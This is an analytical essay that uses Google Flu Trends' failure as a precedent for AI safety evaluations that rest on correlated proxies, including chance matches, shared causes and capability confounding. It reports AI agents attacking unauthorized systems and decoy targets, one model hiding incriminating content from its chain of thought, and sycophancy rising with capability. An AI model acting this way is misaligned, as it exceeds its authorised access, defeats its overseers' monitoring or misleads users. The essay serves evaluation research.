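# Google Flu Trends as a precedent for AI safety metrics that rest on correlation

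## Google Flu Trends and AI safety tests as proxies

Google Flu Trends was a public web service that used Google searches to estimate how much influenza was circulating. Google ran it from 2008 to 2015, and for a few years commentators cited it as a model of what large data sets could do. *The Parable of Google Flu* recounts that news broke in February 2013 that the service was predicting more than double the official American figure, even though Google had built it to predict that figure.

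AI developers have a similar measurement problem. They can't observe in advance how a model will behave once the public has it, so they use safety evaluations, which are tests whose results serve as evidence of how safely the model will behave. Whether Google Flu Trends is a warning for these tests depends on why its estimates went wrong and whether the tests could go wrong for the same reason.

### Flu figures and search queries

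The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks flu through doctor visits for influenza-like illness (ILI) rather than by counting cases directly. CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* defines ILI as a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough, a sore throat or both. The headline number is the percentage of all visits reported by the network's clinics in a week that were for ILI, with each state weighted by population. About 4,000 providers now report each week. Because no test for the virus is required, any respiratory infection that causes a fever and a cough can be counted. Until the 2021–22 season, the definition excluded patients whose illness had a known cause other than flu, so the figure that Google tried to match was a little narrower than today's.

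The delay comes from the reporting cycle. A surveillance week runs from Sunday to Saturday. CDC asks for reports by the following Tuesday afternoon and publishes the national figure that Friday. A patient who sees a doctor on Saturday therefore appears in the figure six days later, and one who went on the Sunday that began the week appears after twelve. The figure is still preliminary at that point, because late reports keep arriving.

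Google offered to close that gap. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) described a method that estimated ILI for each region of the United States with a lag of about one day. The method assumed that people who fall ill search for symptoms and remedies, and Google sees those searches at once. Google picked about 40 of 50 million common queries, choosing ones whose past volume had risen and fallen with CDC's figures, and fitted a formula that turned their combined share of all searches into an estimated share of doctor visits. The intended readers included health officials, some of whom use these kinds of numbers to make expensive decisions, such as how to stock and distribute vaccine.

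A target is the property one wants to know, and a proxy is a quantity measured in its place because it is easier or faster to get. For Google Flu Trends, the target was flu activity and the proxy was search volume. Google treated ILI as the truth to be matched, although ILI is itself a proxy for infections. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, applies the same terms to AI tests and adds that showing a proxy has diverged from its target requires an independent measure of the target.

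Correlation is the degree to which two quantities move together. The usual measure is Pearson's coefficient. For weekly values $x_t$ of the proxy and $y_t$ of the target, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})(y_t - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}}$$

and it runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. According to Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Google's original model reached 0.906 against CDC's figures between September 2003 and March 2009. That is high, but the coefficient leaves out a good deal. It is silent on causes. It also ignores the overall level: a proxy that read exactly double the target every week would score a perfect 1. Cook and colleagues therefore reported the typical size of the gap as well.

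Held-out data are data that a model's builders keep out of selection and fitting and use only to test the result. Google held out one flu season. The model matched that season about as well as the seasons it was fitted to, and Cook and colleagues took this as a sign that it had not merely been fitted to the quirks of its sample. The check was sensible, but at the time it could only test the model on ordinary seasonal flu, because every season in the five years of data was an ordinary outbreak.

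### From launch to closure

Google announced Google Flu Trends on 11 November 2008. In a post the next day, *How we help track flu trends* (2008), the company described a correlation between flu-related queries and actual flu, and said it hoped doctors and the public would use the tool to prepare. A new flu strain, H1N1, reached the United States the following spring. The original model underestimated illness during that pandemic, and Google launched a revised one on 24 September 2009.

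The revised model ran for almost four years. In the 2012–13 season, its estimates were too high. *Google Disease Trends*, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, gives an estimate of 10.56% for a January week in which CDC reported 4.52%. Google retrained the model by the original method in August 2013 (date from *Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting*). A deeper change followed a year later, when Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, announced a model that would take in CDC's figures during the season. Until then, Google had used the official data only for the initial training.

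On 20 August 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* that it would stop maintaining its own site and would pass the search data to research partners, including Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and CDC. It kept the historical estimates available and did not mention the errors.

Accounts differ on how often Google refitted the model in between, which matters when judging whether neglect caused its errors. Cook and colleagues, most of them Google staff, wrote in 2011 that the company updated its models annually, and Stefansen also wrote that it retrained them once a year. Copeland and colleagues, also at Google, wrote after the 2012–13 season that the company had updated the model only once since launch, because the 2009 model had kept performing well. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) says Google never refitted the model after 2009, but Google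 changed it in 2013 and 2014. Copeland and colleagues give the most specific account, and it fits the known dates best.

### How developers test a model for safety

A large language model starts as a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. OpenAI uses this second stage to teach its models to write out a chain of thought, or step-by-step working, before they answer. Developers don't write the resulting behaviour down as rules, and nobody can yet reliably determine it from the network's internal numbers, so developers learn what a model does largely by testing it.

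They publish many of the results in a document released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a recent one, for a model that came out on 3 September 2026. The system card and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) together include an example of each of the main kinds of safety signal.

The most familiar kind is the benchmark score, which comes from marking a model's answers to a set of tasks. On OpenAI's set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score is meant to indicate how the model will respond to real attackers, but it covers only attacks that somebody has already thought of, and OpenAI cautions that results on such adversarial sets do not represent real traffic. Benchmarks also have their own version of the held-out problem,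 because a model may have seen the test material in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI had "contamination concerns" and built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently.

In a staged scenario, testers build a situation that tempts the model to misbehave. OpenAI built one after its agents, while working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. Each ExploitGym problem asks the model to capture a hidden string, the "flag", from a vulnerable target. OpenAI took the hardest problems and planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the model was not authorized to attack. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately.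 The attack rate measures what happened in the test about as directly as possible, but it is a proxy for respect for limits in general, because the test has only two planted services in one unusual kind of task. OpenAI makes the same point about Astra's rate of zero.

Developers also read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI re-ran 54,218 internal coding tasks in simulation with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought. Astra was flagged for serious misconduct 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times (0.135%). The target is what the model is doing and why, and the proxy is what it writes about that. In the same document, OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what the reasoning contains. Fewer flags could therefore mean that Astra misbehaved less,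 that its misbehaviour left less of a written trace, or both.

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a network's activations, the numerical values its units take on while it works on an answer, instead of its written output. Researchers collect activations from examples they have already labelled, say as honest or deceptive, and train the probe to tell the groups apart. OpenAI added activation classifiers that detect cyber abuse to the safeguards around GPT-5.6, and built on those safeguards for Astra. The target in that case is abuse, and the proxy is a pattern of activations that correlated with abuse in the training examples. Probes may soon become more important, since OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating as written reasoning becomes less informative.

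OpenAI has already based decisions on these signals. On 7 August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability, roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human guidance. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Four weeks later, it released the model. By then it knew that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but it wrote that Astra's alignment results "make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public".

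The second decision relies much more on a proxy than the first. By 1 September OpenAI had direct evidence of Astra's capability, having watched it build working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. The case for release rested partly on things Astra had not done in tests, which required assuming that its behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI is not unusual in this. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) write that static benchmarks inform real decisions, including deployment criteria, procurement guidelines and public policy, despite being poorly suited to predicting how deployed systems perform.

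### The argument from precedent

Put as an argument, the comparison runs like this:

1. Google chose its flu proxy because it correlated with the official figures, and the proxy failed.
2. Developers choose some AI safety signals, or come to trust them, because those signals have gone along with safe behaviour so far.
3. So those signals can fail in the way the flu proxy failed.

No published work appears to apply the record of Google Flu Trends to AI safety evaluations, so the argument that it is a precedent for them is a hypothesis. *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers* (2020) comes closest. It uses Google Flu Trends to warn AI researchers about proxy variables, and notes that Google's search algorithms could change from year to year outside the flu team's control, but it discusses predictive systems in general. Weidinger and colleagues draw lessons for AI evaluation from other fields,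 but the fields they use are transportation, aerospace and pharmaceuticals.

Cases at OpenAI and Anthropic already show that safety signals can fail, so the Google Flu Trends precedent isn't needed to establish that. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it misbehaved in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. The precedent could add an explanation of how signals fail, which developers could use to identify which signals to distrust, and when.

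The second premise fits probes, which are correlations by construction, much better than it fits the decoy test, which OpenAI designed to resemble a failure that had already happened. Many of the other signals fall in between. For example, OpenAI calls deceiving users "a plausible proxy" for a model's general tendency to put finishing the task above safety. That is a judgement about which behaviours go together, and it could be right for one generation of models and wrong for the next. Google could see how far off its estimate was when it got CDC's figure within two weeks, but no agency publishes a weekly count of how often AI models deceive people.

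The first premise is the weaker one. Google chose the search terms by correlation, and the estimates failed, but the way Google chose the terms may not be why they failed. The popular explanation is that some of the 50 million candidate terms matched the flu curve by luck. If so, the warning applies most to probes and other signals picked from a large pool, and barely applies to the decoy test. But if the terms did track illness and people then began to search differently, a signal with a sound basis could fail too.

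## Chance matches from searching many candidates

A chance match is a correlation between unrelated quantities that appears because someone compared many candidates against few data points. Google compared 50 million search queries against flu data. Whether luck could have produced its flu model also depends on how the selection worked and how much independent information the flu data held. The amount of independent information matters far more than the number of queries.

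### How Google chose the search terms

Ginsberg and colleagues counted each query exactly as people typed it, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" were separate candidates. They divided each query's weekly count in a place by the total number of searches there that week to get its query fraction. They fitted their models to the CDC's percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness (ILI) in each of nine regions, over 128 weeks between September 2003 and March 2007. They left out weeks outside the flu season because the CDC gave no figures for them.

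They first tested every query on its own, with the model

$$\text{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon$$

Here $P$ is the share of doctor visits for ILI, $Q$ is the query fraction, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are constants to fit, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The logit of a share $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which maps numbers between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. Fitting one model per query per region gives 450 million models.

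To score a query, the Google Flu Trends team split each region's 128 weeks of data into four equal parts. They fitted the model on three parts (96 weeks) and correlated its estimates with the CDC's figures for the fourth (32 weeks). Repeating this with each part held out in turn gave four correlations per region, or 36 across the nine regions. They applied Fisher's Z-transformation to each correlation, $z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which spreads out values close to 1, and ranked the queries by the mean of the transformed values.

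Next they summed the query fractions of the top-ranked queries, varying how many they included. The top 45 gave the best estimates. Performance fell steeply when they added the 81st query, "oscar nominations". With the 45 fixed, they fitted one final pair of constants to all 1,152 data points (nine regions times 128 weeks). Across the regions, the correlation with CDC's figures averaged 0.90 and ranged from 0.80 to 0.96. On 42 later weeks, which they had kept out of every earlier step, it averaged 0.97 and ranged from 0.92 to 0.99.

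Only that last figure tests whether the match arose by chance. The four-way split gave little protection, because changes of scale don't affect correlation. Fitting two constants on 96 weeks and then correlating the predictions with flu in the other 32 gives nearly the same result as correlating the raw query with flu in those 32 weeks, unless the relation changes sign. The ranking therefore used all 128 weeks, and a query that happened to match flu in all of them would have scored well. The choice of 45 queries has the same weakness, because the weeks used to make it had already been used to rank the queries.

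### The best match that luck can produce

Suppose that $N$ candidates have nothing to do with the target or with one another, and that there are $n$ independent observations. Each candidate will still show some correlation with the target. After Fisher's transformation, these chance correlations follow roughly a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. The largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution lies near the value that one draw in $N$ exceeds, which is $\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Undoing the transformation (its inverse is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh) gives the best correlation to expect from luck alone:

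$$r_{\max} \approx \tanh\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For 50 million candidates, $\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ is 5.49. For 1,000 it is 3.09.

| Independent observations | Best chance match, 50 million candidates | Best chance match, 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,152 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 128 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.985 | 0.88 |

If Google really had 1,152 independent observations, no single query could have come anywhere near 0.90 by luck.

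Google added 45 queries together, though, and combining chance matches makes the fit look much better. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) worked out the theory of the best chance fit, including fits that combine several variables. In one example, which used gene data from 90 people, a standard method picked 25 of 47,292 measurements that together had a correlation of 0.92 with the activity of a chosen gene. They would not treat that as a finding until they had compared it with the best fit that any 25 unrelated measurements could produce by chance.

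The effect is easy to estimate for an equally weighted sum. If $k$ terms each correlate at $r$ with the target and otherwise have nothing in common, their errors partly cancel, and the sum correlates at

$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)r^2}}$$

With 1,152 independent observations, the top 45 chance matches would each correlate with the flu data at about 0.15, and their sum would correlate at about 0.70. With 128 observations, the sum would reach about 0.95. These figures are rough because Google's queries did not carry equal weight, but they show that a fit of 0.90 to the training data is weak evidence that the queries had anything to do with flu.

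### How many independent observations Google had

The nominal 1,152 is much too high. Nine regions that share the same winter outbreak are closer to one region measured nine times. A formula from survey sampling, due to Leslie Kish, gives a rough idea of the loss. If $k$ measurements have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$ with one another, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

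independent ones, a number known as the effective sample size. If the nine regional flu curves correlated at 0.8 on average (a value chosen for illustration), they would be worth 1.2 regions. Ginsberg and colleagues argued that a random query is considerably less likely to fit all nine regions than to fit one. That is right to the extent that the regions differed.

Successive weeks aren't independent either, because flu activity this week is usually close to last week's. As this correlation of a series with its own past approaches 1, the series becomes "essentially a single observation", as *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) puts it. Random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, are the extreme case. Two unconnected random walks often correlate strongly, and more data doesn't help. *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck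 paths* (2021) explains that their correlation remains spread over the whole range from −1 to 1 however long they run.

Flu is less extreme than that, so a correction is possible. *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) traces the idea to the statistician M. S. Bartlett in 1935. In the simplest case, each series keeps a fixed fraction of its deviation from one week to the next, $\rho_x$ for one and $\rho_y$ for the other, and $n$ weeks are worth

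$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n \cdot \frac{1-\rho_x\rho_y}{1+\rho_x\rho_y}$$

Yang et al. (2015), who built a later flu model from search data, used last week's ILI figure as a baseline estimate for this week's. Within the flu seasons from 2009 to 2015, this estimate correlated with the true figure at between 0.83 and 0.95, which gives a realistic range for the week-to-week correlation. If a candidate query was about as smooth as the flu curve, Google's 128 weeks were equivalent to between 7 and 24 independent observations. That range is plausible because the data covered four winters, and the height, timing and width of each winter's peak describe most of the curve.

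So the bottom two rows of the table apply, and in those rows chance alone could give a single query a correlation of 0.87 or more. The number of candidates matters much less than the number of independent observations. With 20 observations, cutting the candidates from 50 million to 1 million lowers the best chance match only from 0.87 to 0.82, while halving the observations instead raises it to 0.97.

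### Whether Google's terms were lucky

It was therefore reasonable to suspect that some of the matches were coincidences. In March 2014, David Lazer, the political scientist who led a critique of Google Flu Trends in *Science*, told the press that matching so many terms to about 1,100 data points was bound to return some nonsense, "just like monkeys can type Shakespeare eventually". According to Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*, Google removed the obviously spurious terms by a logic that remained unclear. The critique in *Science* also said that the developers had removed terms such as those about high school basketball, and that this should have warned them that they were overfitting, meaning that the model was fitting accidents of the sample.

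In the original paper, by contrast, Ginsberg and colleagues mention high school basketball once, as a topic among the top 100 queries that fell outside the model. They say this was because it ranked below 45th, and that they set the cutoff there because it gave the best estimates. Doornik (2009), an early outside reader, understood the method in the same way. The developers also say they deliberately did not remove irrelevant queries beforehand, partly because finding the top of the list full of queries unrelated to flu would have shown that the method didn't work.

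By the developers' own classification, all of the top 45 queries were related to influenza, while 19 of the next 55 were not. If those 19 had been scattered at random through the top 100, the chance of all of them falling outside the top 45 would have been about 1 in 500,000. Either the ranking separated flu queries from the rest, or someone edited the list.

Google never published the list, so nobody outside the company can settle this directly, but there is some good indirect evidence. In 2011 Google released a public tool, Google Correlate, that took any data series and returned the search terms that best matched it. Google (2011) wrote that finding correlated terms this way "is how we built Google Flu Trends". In *Google Correlate Whitepaper*, Mohebbi, Vanderkam and colleagues (2011) describe the selection as automated and needing no prior knowledge of which queries ought to match.

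Yang et al. ran the public tool on flu data up to March 2009 and printed all 100 terms it returned. Eighteen, close to Google's 19, appear to have nothing to do with illness, including "college basketball standings", "aloha ski" and "virginia wrestling". The list appears to be in order of fit, and if so, the first unrelated term, "vegas shows march", ranks 46th. Three queries that Cook and colleagues name as part of Google's original model, "symptoms of flu", "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia", come before it. The list can't match Google's exactly, because the public tool used national data and Google used regional data, and this search covered two more years. But it shows that an automated ranking can put the flu queries at the top without anyone removing unrelated terms by hand.

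The held-out weeks are even better evidence, because a query that matched four winters by luck would be unlikely to match the fifth. Even if the 42 held-out weeks were worth only five independent observations, an unrelated series picked in advance would reach a correlation of 0.97 only about once in 300 tries. This was also a single test of a finished model, so there was no large pool from which to pick a winner. The test applied to the sum of the 45 queries, so a few chance matches could have been among them, but they can't have produced most of the fit.

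Chance probably influenced which flu queries Google selected. In 2009, Google revised the model using the same basic method, but allowed less common queries and added data from the pandemic. Cook and colleagues report that the new version had about 160 queries and shared only 11 with the original, which suggests that many queries fit the data about equally well. The replacements were still related to flu (72% contained the word "flu"), so a coincidental match with basketball can't explain why the revised model later reported more than double the official figure.

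The 18 terms that nearly made the original list don't look like random matches either. Nearly all are about spring break, skiing, March weather, or sports and shows with a season. The 50 million queries cover every subject people search for, so chance alone would not produce a cluster around March. When Yang et al. repeated the search with data up to May 2010, which included a pandemic that did not follow the usual flu season, the spurious terms were gone. These queries matched flu because both follow the time of year. That relation is real and repeatable, so testing on a held-out winter would not have exposed the problem.

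### Chance matches among AI safety signals

Chance matches are a poor explanation of what happened to Google Flu Trends, but the conditions for them exist in AI safety research. Suppose a researcher wants an easily measured signal that predicts how safely models behave, and has 20 models whose behaviour is already well documented. If every benchmark, sub-score, prompt wording and internal measurement counts as a candidate, 1,000 is a modest number. The best candidate would correlate with safe behaviour at about 0.63 even if none were related to it. With fewer models, a single comparison can mislead without any search. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the correlation between two agent-safety scores was −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across eighteen.

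Twenty models also provide fewer than 20 independent observations, because developers release them in families that share training data and methods. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that process both images and text and found that their errors correlated at 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. The 17 models were statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

Three is too low for the formula for the best chance match, though, and the number of model families is a more sensible lower guide. A correlation across models depends on the differences between them, so similarity shared by all the models doesn't affect it, and only the extra similarity within families reduces the effective number of models. If the 20 models came from seven families of near-copies, the best of 1,000 unrelated signals would reach a correlation of about 0.91.

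Developers often use language models as judges of whether an answer was harmful or honest. Agreement among several judges is weaker evidence when the models tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which by Kish's formula makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. These were language tasks and not safety judgments, but if safety judges share errors in the same way, a signal can "replicate" across several of them and gain little support.

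Outsiders often can't tell how many candidates there were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, start with a case where Meta privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a public ranking site and released the best. Variants of one model resemble each other, so 27 of them inflate the top score less than 27 unrelated models would. Yang and Chen find that 27 variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent tries, under a range of assumptions about how alike the variants are. Outsiders can't see how similar private variants are either, so Yang and Chen report how many hidden tries a published lead could survive at each level of similarity. The same problem would arise if a developer tried hundreds of safety signals and published only the one that worked.

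Searches inside a neural network involve much larger pools of candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience experiment in which standard analysis found brain regions in a dead salmon that seemed to respond to human emotions. The AI version used an untrained language model with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and checked many components of its activations for correlation with whether the review was positive. Several passed the usual significance test, as expected when checking so many, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove them. However, a probe trained on the same random network also did better than guessing on sentences outside its training set. This is more likely because the words of the review leave traces in the activations, even when the network does nothing useful with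 them, than because of chance.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, corrects for chance matches. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a network's activations into separate features, 32,768 in this case. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active and tested which of them carried information about whether a film review was positive. For each feature he constructed a "knockoff", an artificial copy that had the same statistical relations to the other features but no link of its own to the reviews. He kept a feature only if its link to the reviews was stronger than its copy's, by a margin wide enough to hold the expected share of false finds to 10%. This left 129 features. He treats the other 75% as noise, but that goes too far, because a filter this strict will also discard features with a weak but real link.

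Enkhbayar had 4,096 sentences. With that many independent examples, the best chance correlation even among all 32,768 features is only about 0.06, so a strong match on a single feature would be hard to attribute to chance. A probe can fit chance patterns more easily because it combines many activations. If it has at least as many inputs as training examples, it can usually separate any labels perfectly, including random ones, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative.

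This assumes that the examples are independent. Labelled examples of deception are much harder to obtain than film reviews, and if a developer generated 4,096 of them by rewording ten scenarios, the effective number of independent examples could be close to ten. The best of 32,768 unrelated features would then correlate with the labels at about 0.91.

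## Shared causes in flu data and in safety scores

A shared cause, which statisticians also call a confounder, affects both the proxy and the target, so they correlate even though neither influences the other. Winter, for example, raises both ski searches and flu cases. Unlike a chance match, this correlation repeats from year to year, and it disappears only when the target stops following the shared cause, such as when flu spreads in late spring.

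Shared causes can produce high correlations. If the shared cause $C$ is the only link between proxy $P$ and target $T$, and the relations are linear, then

$$r_{PT} = r_{PC} \cdot r_{TC}$$

If a search query correlates with winter weather at 0.9, a disease correlates with winter weather at 0.8, and weather is the only link between them, the query will correlate with the disease at 0.72, even if nobody who types the query is ill.

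### Flu outside winter

Google's training data covered only flu-season weeks, so it could not show whether a search query tracked flu or only winter. Ginsberg and colleagues also used the model to produce estimates for the rest of the year, which they called unvalidated. Data from ordinary summers would not have helped much, because few people have flu then, and a query that people type only in winter would be rare in those weeks too. Distinguishing the two kinds of query would have required weeks outside winter in which many people had flu.

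Cook and colleagues compared the original Google Flu Trends model with CDC's figures for the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic, from 29 March to 2 August 2009. They left out two weeks around the start of May, when media coverage was exceptionally heavy. The correlation between the model's estimates and CDC's figures fell from 0.906 before the pandemic to 0.29. The revised model reached 0.945 over the same weeks, but Google had trained it on them, so that result shows only that some set of queries could fit the wave.

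In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) estimated the level of influenza-like illness to expect each week without an epidemic, then added up each source's excess above that level over the whole wave. For the United States, the excess was 10.3 percentage points in CDC's figures and 0.3 in Google's original model, or about 3% as much. In New York City, where the spring wave hit harder than any other epidemic that decade, the excess was 55.5 points in emergency-department records and 1.3 in Google's estimates.

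The autumn wave was a fairer test of the revised model, because most of it came after the model launched in September. Olson and colleagues found that the model registered 74% of the national excess that autumn. Despite its fit of 0.945 to the spring wave, the model reproduced only 28% of that wave's excess in New York City, compared with 94% nationally.

### What the original model was tracking

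Cook and colleagues sorted each model's queries by topic and worked out each topic's share of the model's total search volume.

| Topic | Sample query | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu complication | "pnumonia" (a common misspelling) | 42% | 6% |
| Symptoms of a complication | "symptoms of bronchitis" | 6% | 11% |
| Related disease | "strep throat" | 16% | <1% |
| Antibiotic | "amoxicillin" | 12% | 0% |
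| Cold or flu remedy | "robitussin" | 12% | 4% |
| Specific flu symptom | "fever" | 6% | 39% |
| General flu symptoms | "early signs of the flu" | 2% | 30% |
| Name for flu | "influenza a" | <1% | 3% |

Complications and their symptoms made up 48% of the original model's search volume, and flu symptoms only 8%. Bronchitis, pneumonia and strep throat have many causes besides influenza, and a lot of those are also more common in winter. Antibiotics don't treat flu. Every query in the model related to illness, but most of the volume came from searches that would rise in any winter with a lot of coughs and sore throats.

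Lazer (2014) called the original model "part flu detector, part winter detector". The table supports a version of this description in which the winter terms were about other winter illnesses rather than high school basketball.

The behaviour of individual queries fits this version. Cook and colleagues modelled single queries separately and found that "symptoms of flu", "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had all closely tracked CDC's figures before 2009. During the pandemic, "symptoms of flu" kept tracking them, while estimates from the other two were clearly too low. Google's formula could not use this difference because it added all the queries into one number, a weakness that Santillana (2014) also criticised. Once Google included pandemic weeks in the training data, the selection method dropped the queries about antibiotics and nearly all of those about related diseases.

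A model that tracked only the time of year would have done worse in the 2009 pandemic than the original Google Flu Trends model did. CDC's figures for the pandemic peaked in October, while the six previous seasons peaked between late December and early March. The original model peaked in the same week of October as CDC's figures and correlated with them at 0.916 over the whole second wave. Its estimates were much too low, but it was responding to something other than the time of year.

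*U.S. Flu Forecasts* (2009), an outside forecast from that September, gives the same impression. It reported a Google estimate of 0.83% for a week when CDC's figure was 3.55%. The forecaster ignored the level of Google's estimates and applied only their week-to-week changes to the latest CDC figure. For seven weeks that summer, this gave better estimates than his usual blend of models. The description "part flu detector, part winter detector" therefore seems about right, with much of the level due to winter.

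Cook and colleagues offer other explanations. The complications of H1N1 may have differed from those of seasonal flu, in which case people would have searched less for bronchitis and pneumonia in any season. Olson and colleagues point out that the patients were unusually young, which could have had a similar effect. People may also choose different search words when they fall ill in summer than in winter. The data can't separate these explanations from the winter reading, because the new virus and the unusual season arrived together. A new strain that first appeared in January could have separated them, since complication searches would have tracked the outbreak if the season was the problem and stayed low if the illness was.

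Cook and colleagues' last explanation is that the official figures were too high, because frightened people go to the doctor with milder symptoms, which raises ILI. Cook and colleagues cite evidence that more people sought care in the first wave than in the second (61% against 43%). This difference can't explain much of the gap, since shrinking CDC's spring excess in that proportion would only raise Google's share of it from 3% to about 4%.

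### Two descriptions of the same miss

Ginsberg and colleagues had considered a pandemic in their original paper, but they warned of the opposite error, that worried healthy people might search for flu and push the estimates too high. Google guarded against this by leaving out terms that people search because of the news. Google's *Flu Trends comes to Europe* (2009), published a few weeks after the company replaced the model, explained why "swine flu" was not among the queries and reported "a close 0.92 correlation with official U.S. flu data" for the previous season.

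Two years later Cook and colleagues, most of them at Google, concluded in their abstract that both models "performed well prior to and during" the pandemic. Olson and colleagues, three of them at New York City's health department, quoted that conclusion and disagreed, writing that Google Flu Trends ended up "completely missing the first wave".

The two groups agree about the data. Cook and colleagues acknowledge in the body of their paper that the original model did poorly in the first wave. They base their overall verdict on a correlation of 0.912 for the whole pandemic, most of which comes from the much larger autumn wave. The correlation for the first wave alone depends heavily on which weeks are included. Olson and colleagues used every week from 26 April to 1 August and got an $R^2$ of 0.91, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95 instead of 0.29. One likely reason it is so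 high is that both curves mostly fell over those weeks as summer approached. Olson and colleagues still judged that the model had missed the wave, because a correlation doesn't measure how large the estimates are.

Olson and colleagues' description is more useful because health officials most need a surveillance system at the start of an unfamiliar outbreak. At that point, Google Flu Trends estimated less flu than usual.

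### General capability as a shared cause

General capability is the obvious candidate for a shared cause in AI safety scores. A more capable model is better at understanding questions, following instructions and working out what the tester wants, so it can score higher on a safety test even if it is no more inclined to behave well.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first large attempt to measure this. Their models, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, are long out of date, but later work builds on the method. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then looked for the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differed most. The weights $w_j$ of that sum are called the first principal component, and model $i$, with rescaled result $B_{ij}$ on test $j$, gets the capability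 score

$$c_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}$$

This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and computed the Spearman correlation ($\rho$) between the two rankings.

Two of the benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, were then popular measures of alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, correlated with capability at 78.7%. Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public vote between two anonymous answers, correlated at 62.1%. The 12 capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these alignment scores were about as closely related to capability as the capability tests were to each other. Ren and colleagues found this problem in around half of the safety benchmarks they examined. They called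 the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains "safetywashing".

Scores on the other half did not rise with capability, and some fell. More capable models were more sycophantic, more often repeating the answer the user preferred (−66.8%), and they knew more that would help someone build biological weapons (−87.5%). Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to correlate with capability and tests of behaviour often don't, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

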